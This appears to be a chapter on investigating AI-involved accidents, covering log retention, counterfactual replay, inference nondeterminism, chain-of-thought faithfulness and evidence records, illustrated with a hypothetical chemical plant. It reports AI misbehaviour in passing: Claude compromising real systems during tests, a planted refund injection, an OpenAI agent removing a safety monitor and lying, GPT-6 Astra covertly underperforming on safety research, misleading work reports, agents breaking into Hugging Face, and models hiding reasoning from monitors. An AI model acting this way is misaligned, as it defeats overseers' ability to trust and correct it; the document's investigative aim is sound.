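Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing old transcripts. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the real internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised real systems, the earliest in April. According to ITmedia, the review at first concentrated on cybersecurity evaluations that were meant to run without internet access. Anthropic later extended it to cover search tests on real websites and its own staff's use of Claude. The false tip came from a task on live web pages, so the original review would probably have missed it.

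How long companies should keep records depends partly on how late errors are discovered. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 60 days, it would have had no record of the false tip by 28 September. Keeping every record is not enough, since Anthropic had the transcript from the start and still took 72 days to find the false tip. At the chemical plant, the AI system might recommend reopening a valve while a permit to work was in force, and the supervisor might approve it, on a day when the pipe happened to be empty. The log would contain the same error as on the day of the accident, but nobody would have a reason to open it. Somebody would have to search for such cases routinely, for example by comparing every recommendation with the permits in force at the time.

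### Which links were needed and which were missing

To explain how input led to action, investigators in every case needed three things: a record of how the software represented the situation, the rule or instruction that connected this representation to a response, and a timed record of the response. The software represented the situation as a bicycle in the next lane in Tempe, a side impact in San Francisco, and an assigned road at the mine. Raw sensor data could not have replaced the record of this representation. The Tempe video shows a woman with a bicycle, but it does not show that the system had labelled her a vehicle.

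The records often did not show why the software interpreted its input as it did. Investigators could establish that the system in Tempe switched labels and that Claude invented a witness, but not why. There was also little evidence of human checking. Uber could not document its managers' reviews, and the weakness at the mine was in how staff controlled changes. Outsiders rarely had a copy of the decisive data from any source other than the company under investigation. Better logging inside the AI system could at most narrow the first of these three gaps. The other two depend on whether managers write down what they check and on who holds the records.

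## Finding which step caused the action

Suppose the chemical plant kept a complete log in the right order. Investigators would know that the AI system retrieved an outdated isolation procedure and recommended reopening the valve, and that the supervisor approved. They still wouldn't know whether the outdated procedure mattered, because the system might have recommended the same thing after reading the current one. Causal attribution means establishing which step of a process made the difference to its outcome. This depends on what would have happened if a step had gone differently, which a log doesn't record.

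### Why reading the log is not enough

An earlier step can cause a harmful action, even though the last step is easier to suspect because it is closest to the harm. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Blaming the step that issued the refund would be a mistake, because it only carried out a decision the agent had made one step earlier.

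Developers often use a second AI model to read the log and identify the decisive step. Shah puts the best accuracy of this method at about 14% on a widely used benchmark. Some later methods score higher, but Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that high scores can be misleading. In the benchmarks they examined, the step labelled decisive was usually the last one, so a rule that always picked the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. The same rule did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step they could confirm by rerunning the task.

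Only 66 of their 596 failed runs had a decisive step of this kind. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing, and no single action had made the goal impossible to reach. The plant's AI system could fail in a similar way by never looking up the work permit. The log would not record the missing check, so investigators who insist on blaming a recorded step may blame the wrong thing.

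### Changing one step and comparing outcomes

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause directly. Investigators restore the system to its state just before a step, change that step, let the system continue and compare the outcomes. At the plant, they could replace the outdated procedure with the current one and keep the gas readings the same. If the system still recommends reopening the valve, the outdated procedure probably wasn't decisive. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should support the claim with a test like this, because a person reading a log cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure.

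A single replay can mislead because many models choose their words partly at random, so the system might have done better on a second attempt even with the outdated procedure. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) accounted for this with a placebo. They took 62 failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office and asked 13 AI models to propose one replacement action for each. They then restored the state before the chosen step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, they did the same with the agent's original action. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo. When they forced a strong model to change the last step, it did 17.1 points worse than when it chose the step itself.

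A repair can work without fixing the original cause. The supervisor could have prevented the leak by rejecting the recommendation, even if the outdated procedure was the original cause.

### A worked example with four steps

The result of a replay also depends on what happens to the steps after the changed one. Mahale shows this with a chain of four steps, two of which have no effect on the outcome. Applied to the plant, the chain could look like this:

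1. **Title:** the AI system picks one of two titles for its report at random. The title has no effect on the valve.
2. **Retrieval:** the system retrieves either the current isolation procedure, which forbids reopening the valve, or an outdated one, which allows it. Each has a probability of one half.
3. **Folder:** the system picks one of two folders for the report at random. This has no effect on the valve either.
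4. **Recommendation:** with probability *q* = 0.9, the system recommends what the retrieved procedure implies. Otherwise, it recommends the opposite.

The outcome, *y*, is the chance that the supervisor opens the valve. The supervisor sees both the procedure and the recommendation, so both matter:

*y* = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

Here *a* is 1 if the procedure is outdated and 0 if it is current, *r* is 1 if the system recommends reopening and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the weight of the procedure. With *w* = 0.5, the chance of opening is 1 if the procedure is outdated and the system recommends reopening, 0.5 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is.

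On the day of the accident, the system retrieved the outdated procedure and recommended reopening, so *y* was 1. The recommendation follows the procedure whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, and that day the number was 0.77.

To measure the effect of a step, investigators make its choice again many times under the same rule, average the resulting values of *y*, and subtract the original value. There are three ways to treat the later steps:

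- For the **marginal effect**, the later steps choose again with new random numbers.
- For the **effect under the original randomness**, the later steps choose again with the random numbers from the day of the accident.
- For the **direct effect**, the later steps repeat what they did on the day, whatever the changed step does.

| Step | Marginal effect | Effect under the original randomness | Direct effect |
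|---|---|---|---|
| Title | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Folder | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommendation | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The title and the retrieval have the same marginal effect, even though the title does nothing. When investigators redraw the title and let everything after it run again, the system retrieves a new procedure. Half the time it gets the current one, so the average chance of opening falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval has the same result. Mahale proved that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more replays would not separate them.

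Reusing the original random numbers solves this problem. If only the title changes, the system retrieves the same outdated procedure and makes the same recommendation, so the effect is exactly 0. If the retrieval changes, the recommendation still follows the procedure, because the random number is still 0.77. The chance of opening is then 1 with the outdated procedure and 0 with the current one, which averages to 0.5, so the effect is −0.50.

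The direct effect covers only how seeing the procedure on screen influences the supervisor. With the recommendation to reopen held fixed, the chance of opening is 1 with the outdated procedure and 0.5 with the current one. The average is 0.75, which gives a direct effect of −0.25. The remaining −0.25 of the retrieval's effect comes through the recommendation. This split is less certain than it looks because it relies on the unlikely case where the system reads a procedure that forbids reopening and recommends reopening anyway. With *q* = 0.9, that happens one time in ten.

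### When a decisive step scores zero

Reusing the original random numbers doesn't always work. If the random number on the day had been 0.95 instead of 0.77, the system would have recommended the opposite of what the procedure implied. It would have recommended keeping the valve shut with the outdated procedure on the screen and reopening it with the current one, and *y* would have been 0.5 in both cases. The effect of changing the retrieval would therefore have been exactly 0, the same as the title's.

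This happens in about one run in ten, whenever the random number is 0.9 or higher. In a simulation of 20,000 runs, Mahale found a rate of 9.74%. Averaging over more replays of such a run would not help, because the influences through the screen and the recommendation cancel exactly. The marginal effect of the retrieval is also 0 on these runs. Only the direct effect, which is still −0.25 if the procedure was outdated, shows that the retrieval had an influence.

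The two influences cancel exactly only when they have equal weight, and the exact cancellation disappeared when Mahale tried other values of *w*. Mahale kept *w* = 0.5 because it is the worst case for the method. An exact zero therefore does not prove that a step was harmless. Investigators need the original random numbers to find out whether two influences cancelled.

A step can also score zero because redrawing it can't change its action. If *q* were 1, the recommendation would always follow the procedure, so every redraw would return the same one. The same goes for a fixed rule that opens the valve whenever three detectors read low. Mahale suggests reporting how often the redraw changed the step's action, since a zero means little if the action never changed. Investigators could still test such a step by forcing a different action.

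Opposing influences also make it hard to measure what share of an effect passed through later steps. An outdated procedure might make the supervisor more willing to open the valve but also cause a later check to raise a warning. In one of Mahale's examples, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through later steps is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Dividing 0.40 by 0.30 gives a share of 133%, which is more than the whole effect. Mahale had planned to rank steps by this share, but noticed the flaw before collecting any data.

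### Two questions with different answers

Shah's method uses the marginal effect and deals with its main weakness by picking the latest step at which choosing again still has a statistically clear effect on the outcome. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, because later changes no longer rescue the run.

Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the four-step chain, and it picked the recommendation step every time. Choosing the step with the largest effect under the original randomness picked the retrieval step in 52 runs. The two methods agreed only in the other eight, where the recommendation had gone against the procedure and the retrieval scored zero.

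Both methods can be right, because they answer different questions. Shah's rule finds the last point at which the outcome could still have changed, which at the plant is the recommendation. Mahale's measure finds the step where the choice itself made the most difference, which is usually the retrieval. The first finding suggests adding a check just before a recommendation reaches the supervisor, while the second suggests removing outdated procedures from the system's library. If investigators report "the cause" without explaining which question they answered, managers could adopt one safeguard and overlook the other.

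Sometimes no single step is responsible. Suppose the leak required both an outdated procedure and a detector that read too low. Holding either fault fixed makes the other appear fully responsible, so the two add up to about 200% of the blame. Shah divides the blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds across many different orderings of the steps. In a test where failure required two steps to go wrong together, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about 0. For a safety investigation, the split may matter less than the finding that correcting either fault would have prevented the leak. Under the Chemical Safety Board's broad definition, both faults could count as root causes.

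### Why the same request can produce different answers

These methods all require investigators to rerun the system faithfully. For language models, the usual advice is to set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. The model then always picks the most probable next token, a word or part of a word, so identical requests should produce identical answers.

Models often give different outputs for the same request, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which researchers sent a model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

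This happens because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, 10²⁰ + 0.1 − 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the server adds up the numbers for each request. The plant's request could therefore get a different answer depending on how many other customers were using the server. The differences in the totals are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may change too.

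A server is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever else is in its batch. Engineers can achieve this with calculation routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 completions in Thinking Machines Lab's test were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the new routines, or 42 after some improvement.

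The slowdown has shrunk since then. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% after adding batch-invariant routines to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, reduced this to between 4% and 17%, while the built-in deterministic modes they compared took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. They also found that, without the remedy, changing only the load on the server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

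Batch invariance is of much use to investigators only if the vendor turned it on before the accident. If the original recommendation came from a server without it, a deterministic replay will give the same answer every time, but that answer may differ from the original. Investigators also need to use the same hardware and software versions as the original system, because batch invariance doesn't make results match across different ones. A plant that runs a small model on its own computer, one request at a time, may avoid the problem. Shah found that such a model replayed exactly with a fixed random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices.

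### Other obstacles to replay

An incomplete snapshot can make a replay inaccurate even when no language model is involved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which software tools failed at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed set of rules. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once they saved and restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

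Investigators who compared the restored copies only with each other would have thought the replay was reliable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend replaying the unchanged history first and reporting how often it matches the original. Comparing only the final results would also have missed the problem, because they were the same in every case.

Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, also found that an AI agent can repeat a decision without repeating the steps behind it. One agent handled 50 data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times on 84% of them, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Similarly, a replay at the plant might have reached the same recommendation without retrieving the outdated procedure.

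The model may no longer be available. OpenAI stops accepting requests for a model through its standard interface after a published shutdown date. *Clarification needed*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5, about 16 months after its release. An accident investigation can take longer than that. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that researchers lose access to models when the company retires them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a replay might still be possible, but only with the company's cooperation. Testing a newer model instead would not establish how the retired one behaved.

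External data change too. After the leak, the plant would probably correct its procedures, and the detectors would give new readings. Khatchadourian points out that running an agent against live data tests something different from running it against stored responses. But if the changed step leads the system to request a document that it did not request on the day, there will be no stored response, so investigators would need a copy of the whole document library as it was at the time.

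Some actions are unsafe to repeat. Investigators shouldn't reopen the valve to see whether gas escapes again, so they would have to simulate the control system and the pipe. Shah excluded tools with real side effects for this reason, and Canale and Soulis could restore earlier states only because their retailer was simulated. The supervisor's decision is even harder to replay. Investigators can show the supervisor the same screen with a different procedure, but the supervisor now knows what happened. Replay can therefore provide strong evidence about what the AI system would have recommended, but much weaker evidence about whether the supervisor would have approved it.

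### What records a replay needs

Mahale worked backwards from these methods to a list of 12 requirements, grouped into levels that build on one another.

| Level | What the records allow | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitoring the system as a whole | General technical documentation, and whatever events the provider chooses to log |
| L1 | Recovering the steps behind one decision, in order | (1) An identifier for the run and links between its steps; (2) the type of each step; (3) inputs and outputs, or digital fingerprints of them with the content retrievable; (4) a fixed, recorded rule for scoring the outcome |
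| L2 | Replaying the decision with one step changed | (5) Random numbers that can be regenerated for each step; (6) the probabilities from which the model chose; (7) versions of the model, software and hardware, and whether the server was batch-invariant; (8) a label for each tool stating whether its actions have side effects and can be reversed; (9) the external data that each tool read, and when |
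| L3 | Defending a finding about the cause against challenge | (10) Run records kept as long as the technical documentation; (11) one party responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds each part; (12) effects reported as positive or negative, with the number of cases left out |

On Mahale's reading, EU law will require roughly L0 for most high-risk systems. Most commercial monitoring tools already reach L1, which would let investigators at the plant establish that the system retrieved an outdated procedure. They would need L2 to test whether that procedure caused the system's action.

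Requirement 5 is easy to build in from the start but impossible to add after an accident. Each random number should depend only on the run, the step and the replay number. Otherwise, if changing a retrieval led the system to make one extra choice, every later random number would shift, and the replay would no longer use the original randomness.

Reusing the same random numbers may not produce the same words, because a different procedure changes the model's probabilities. Mahale compared two ways of matching the original run with the changed one, using probability distributions that differed by 18%. The better method made the two runs agree on 82% of choices, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Reusing the random numbers alone gave as little as 0.4% agreement with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The better method needs the model's original probabilities, which is the reason for requirement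 6. Mahale considers this requirement the most expensive on the list and the most likely to be negotiated down.

How the plant organises its records also matters. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor tried to replay decisions from 44 records of AI agents developing financial strategies. It succeeded in all 44 cases when the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, and in none when it received the same files without that arrangement. The auditor could look up only a limited number of items, so a patient human investigator might have replayed some of the decisions from the unarranged files, but would have had to reconstruct the links first.

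The evidence for these causal methods comes from simple constructed examples. Mahale checked the three measures against hand calculations on chains like the one above, and tested the matching of random choices on artificial probabilities rather than on a language model. Shah also used constructed examples with known answers. No company has yet tried to meet Mahale's 12 requirements.

Mahale also designed an experiment on a live, regulated system but could not run it because no such system was available. The experiment would compare the steps that affected the outcome with those that stand out in ordinary monitoring data, such as the slowest step, the step that produced the most text and the final action. Until someone runs it, nobody knows how often investigators who rely on such data would pick the wrong step.

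## Why a system's own explanation is not a record of its decision

Few plants will have kept the random numbers, model versions and document libraries needed for a replay. Investigators can much more easily get a reason in plain English from a language model. Suppose they find this reason for the valve recommendation at the chemical plant: "Gas has stayed below the limit for 30 minutes, so the procedure allows reopening." Its value as evidence depends on when and how the system produced it.

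### Reasoning text, later accounts and heat maps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. If an explanation comes from the chain of thought, investigators know that the model wrote it after receiving its input and before making the recommendation. The text can also show that a piece of information reached the model. For example, if it quotes the number of the work permit in force, the system almost certainly looked the permit up. But the text can't prove that the stated reason was the one that mattered, and the permit may have had an influence even if the text never mentions it.

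The plant may not have the text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues what AI vendors let their customers see, recorded in May 2026 that OpenAI supplied only summaries of its models' reasoning and that some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Investigators who have only a summary do not know exactly what the model wrote.

If someone instead asked the system for its reasons after the leak, the reply is a new output. The model normally keeps no memory of the original calculation and has to work from the transcript, if anyone supplies it, much as an outside reader would. The reply therefore shows only how the system answers when asked, though it may point to a log entry worth checking. It can also be false or incomplete. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026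 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. According to the safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, those models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

In a computed attribution, software estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output, rather than relying on the model to describe itself. The result is often shown as a heat map, with the most influential words in the strongest colour. The Shapley value, which Shah used to divide blame between steps, is one way to calculate this estimate. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions an earlier study that applied it to the individual tokens of a model's reasoning text.

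If a heat map of the plant's recommendation highlighted a clause in the outdated procedure, this would be evidence that the recommendation was sensitive to that clause, and another engineer with the same model could repeat the calculation. But different formulas can produce different maps, so investigators need to know which formula the software used. The map also wouldn't show whether the model had interpreted the clause correctly.

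### Experiments with planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls reasoning text faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. That process is hard to interpret directly, but researchers can influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the influence.

In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models test questions along with hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints, which would mislead an investigator more than no explanation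 would.

Other tests of DeepSeek R1 produced very different figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used cues in multiple-choice questions. R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

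One model's scores have therefore ranged from under 2% to almost 95%, depending on the hint and the questions, so none of these rates can be applied to a chemical plant. The puzzle result is still a warning, because a model would probably treat an outdated isolation procedure as helpful guidance, and R1 hardly ever reported that kind of influence.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026 that these tests are too strict. As Exame reports, they found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This criticism is fair, but it helps investigators only a little. They want to know which document misled the system, and if the written reasoning follows that document without naming it, they have to identify it from other records.

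*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also looked for unfaithful reasoning, but used ordinary test questions with nothing planted in them. It found that models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. At the plant, a system might answer yes both to "Is it safe to reopen the valve?" and to "Should the valve stay shut?"

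In another kind of experiment, researchers cut a model's reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the text they changed. In some of these experiments, models still reached the correct answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites the objection that such tests measure how consistent a model's outputs are rather than how it works internally. Investigators can accept that limitation because they mainly want to know what would have changed the recommendation.

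### Newer models write down less of what matters

The models in the hint experiments are now old, and the evidence on their successors is mostly more discouraging. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

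One of these properties is that models have had to write out their working to solve hard problems. The institute tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and results in mathematics may not carry over to plant operation. But comparing three gas readings with a written procedure takes an engineer far less than 40 minutes, so a model like this might do all of it without writing anything down.

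Newer models also have more control over what their reasoning text contains. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when OpenAI instructed models to modify their reasoning, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures are for texts of about 1,000 tokens. The institute found that models still struggle to leave out specified content throughout texts of tens of thousands of words. It tested models only under explicit instructions and gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

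The trend probably comes from changes that developers will want to keep. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without writing it out, and some changes to model design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase its control over the text, and so can training on text that other models wrote. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a blog post that collects evidence from several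 developers' models, also reports a strong link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. A plant that upgrades its model could therefore lose evidence even if its logging stays the same.

OpenAI investigated a case of this kind after its staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles on safety research. In a follow-up test, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented a coding task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented a matched task as capabilities work. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment either.

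Reading the reasoning can even make a reviewer less likely to notice a problem. In a simulated security exercise by the institute, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of the records when it saw only the actions, and in 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, Exame reports. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, and in other experiments the reasoning helped reviewers catch problems that the actions alone had not revealed. Still, it would be prudent for investigators at the plant to read the readings, lookups and commands before the reasoning text.

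### A summary filed as a measurement

An explanation can faithfully reflect a model's reasoning and still be wrong because the model's input was wrong. Suppose one of a plant's three gas detectors stopped reporting 12 minutes before an AI system recommended reopening a valve. To check the gas level, the system had called a software tool named "gas status", which passes the detector readings to a second language model and returns a summary. According to the summary, gas had been below the limit at all three detectors for 30 minutes. The system stored this sentence with a time stamp, in the same part of the log as the valve positions, and the first model gave it as the reason for its recommendation. The explanation is faithful because the model did rely on that sentence, but the sentence is unsupported because one detector had stopped reporting during those 30 minutes.

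Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, use the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported statement passes through a trusted interface, such as a software tool, and the system then accepts it as a well-supported observation without any added justification. In their view, only a new observation or an independently validated rule can strengthen a statement, so better wording or a more capable model can't.

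They divide tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new statements, which a system should never store as observations. Common agent software labels the output of all three as tool results. If the plant had used a short program to find each detector's highest reading, that would have been a computation, and a well-written one would have reported the missing 12 minutes.

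Adding a second AI system to check the first may not help. Suppose the plant has another model validate each recommendation, and that model reads the same summary and agrees. The log now holds a recommendation and a validation, but both depend on one unsupported sentence. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that such circular justification is inevitable under three assumptions:

- The software treats statements from the agent and from its tools as interchangeable.
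- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- Statements from a language model can influence how much confidence the system places in other statements.

This argument about how systems are built has no experiment behind it, and it doesn't establish how many workplaces use such software. It also seems too strict about generators. A gas detector can also be wrong, but people trust it because technicians have checked it against a known standard. Engineers could likewise compare thousands of generated summaries with the raw readings to measure how often the summaries are wrong. A summary with a known error rate would deserve some trust, although it still shouldn't be filed as a reading.

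If the plant kept the raw detector data and labelled the summary as generated text, investigators could compare the two and find the 12-minute gap in an afternoon. Romanchuk and Bondar also contend that an audit of such a system must fail, because the operator could point only to patterns in the model's parameters when asked what observations the tool's output rested on. This is true only if the tool's inputs are gone.

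### What explanations are good for

Explanations are still worth keeping despite these limits. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and institutes, defended reading a model's reasoning as an imperfect but useful form of oversight. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later OpenAI study, found that most of the models it tested were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so, and that follow-up questions brought out more information.

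Reasoning text has also helped in a real investigation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that the inquiry would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

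At the plant, the text would be evidence of what the system wrote, which matters even if the stated reason is false. If the supervisor's screen displayed the sentence about 30 minutes of low gas, it may well have persuaded the supervisor to approve, whatever produced the recommendation. But the sentence's claims about the gas or the model are hypotheses, and investigators would need other records to corroborate each one.

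| Part of the explanation | What would corroborate it | What a mismatch would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Gas stayed below the limit for 30 minutes | Raw readings from every detector, including any gaps | A faulty summary or missing data |
| The procedure allows reopening | The stored text of the document that the system retrieved | The model misread the procedure |
| The system recommended reopening for these reasons | Replays in which the readings or the procedure differ | Something else drove the recommendation |
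| No mention of a work permit | A list of every lookup the system made | If the permit was looked up, the model ignored it or left it out of the text |

The third row is the hardest to check, because the plant needs a model it can still run and an accurate copy of the original conditions. If it has both, investigators should also repeat the unchanged case several times. If the system recommends reopening every time but gives a different reason on each run, they have little cause to believe any of those reasons.

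## Evidence records: inputs, system state and what the person saw

Investigators need a decision's evidence record to check the AI system's account of its own recommendation. The record should also cover what the equipment did afterwards.

### What to capture for one decision

The table follows a decision from the sensors to the equipment.

| What to record | Question it answers | What investigators lose without it |
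|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings and the clock that timed them | What did the instruments measure, and when? | The ability to tell a bad reading from bad reasoning |
| Preprocessing, such as averaging or summarising | How did the readings change on the way to the model? | Any spike or gap that the processing removed |
| Full text of retrieved documents | What did the system read? | Proof that a procedure was outdated or altered |
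| The complete prompt, or the feature values | What exactly did the model receive? | Signs of missing text or planted instructions |
| Model and software versions | Which system produced the output? | Assurance that later tests use the same system |
| Settings | How much randomness, and which limits, applied? | The ability to tell a changed setting from a model fault |
| Output and its uncertainty | What did the system recommend, and how firmly? | The recommendation itself, and any warning that came with it |
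| Tool calls and their results | What did the system look up or do? | Evidence of a check that it skipped |
| Physical command and confirmed effect | What did the equipment do? | The link between the decision and the harm |

At the invented chemical plant, the detectors, the AI vendor's server and the control system might each use a different clock. If the server's clock ran two seconds fast, a recommendation made just before a gas alarm would appear to have come just after it, as if the system had failed to account for the alarm. The record should therefore state which clock produced each time stamp and how far that clock was from a common reference.

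Preprocessing can hide a hazard even when the software works as intended. Suppose a detector reads 5 parts per million (ppm) for nine minutes and 50 ppm for one minute, and the software passes the model a ten-minute average. The model receives 9.5 ppm, just under a limit of 10, although the gas reached five times the limit. Anyone who saw only the model's input would think the air had been safe throughout.

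A prompt is all the text a language model receives, including standing instructions, readings and retrieved documents. Simpler models instead receive feature values, which are numbers that software calculates from the data. The plant should store the prompt as the software assembled it, because the software may cut off the end of a long procedure to fit the model's length limit. The copy in the plant's library could then contain an exception that the model never received.

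A product name is not enough to identify the model, because a vendor can update a model on its own servers without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a system's behaviour and the model version, configuration and document store that produced it. They regard this as a missing tool. For now, the plant can store the version that the vendor's server reports with each answer, but has to trust that the vendor reports it correctly.

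A language model's written claim that its confidence is high is just more output. A numerical confidence score is more useful, provided someone has compared earlier scores with what turned out to be right.

A command to open a valve does not prove that the valve opened. If the valve stuck until a worker freed it by hand an hour later, the AI system's recommendation would have a much weaker connection to the leak. A position sensor on the valve would show whether and when it opened.

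### What the supervisor saw and did

Evidence of the supervisor's part in the decision should start with an image of the screen, or enough data to redraw it exactly. It should show the system's status display as well as the recommendation. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) suggest indicators that distinguish normal, degraded, abnormal and unsafe behaviour. If a detector had failed but the indicator still read "normal", the supervisor had less reason to look further.

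The record should also cover what the screen did not show. The system may have ranked a second option, such as keeping the valve shut for another half hour, that the supervisor never saw. Raw readings may have been behind a tab. The record should also show whether the supervisor could only approve or reject one proposal, because the word "approved" alone suggests a broader decision.

The record also needs to show how long the supervisor had to respond, how long they took, and the response itself. For an override, where a person rejects or changes the system's output, it needs to show both what the system proposed and what the person chose instead.

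A recorded click on "approve" shows that someone using the supervisor's account pressed a button, but not that they read the recommendation, understood it or felt free to refuse. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a format for recording automated decisions, including human overrides, but accepts that the record cannot show whether the oversight was meaningful. That depends on whether the person had enough time, information and mental capacity to judge.

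The time a person takes to approve something can rule out a review more reliably than it can confirm one. Someone who approves within four seconds has not read a ten-page procedure, but someone who takes four minutes may have read it or may have been on the phone. In Tempe, investigators knew where Uber's operator was looking only because a camera had filmed her face. A less intrusive option for the plant is to log which panels the supervisor opened and how far they scrolled.

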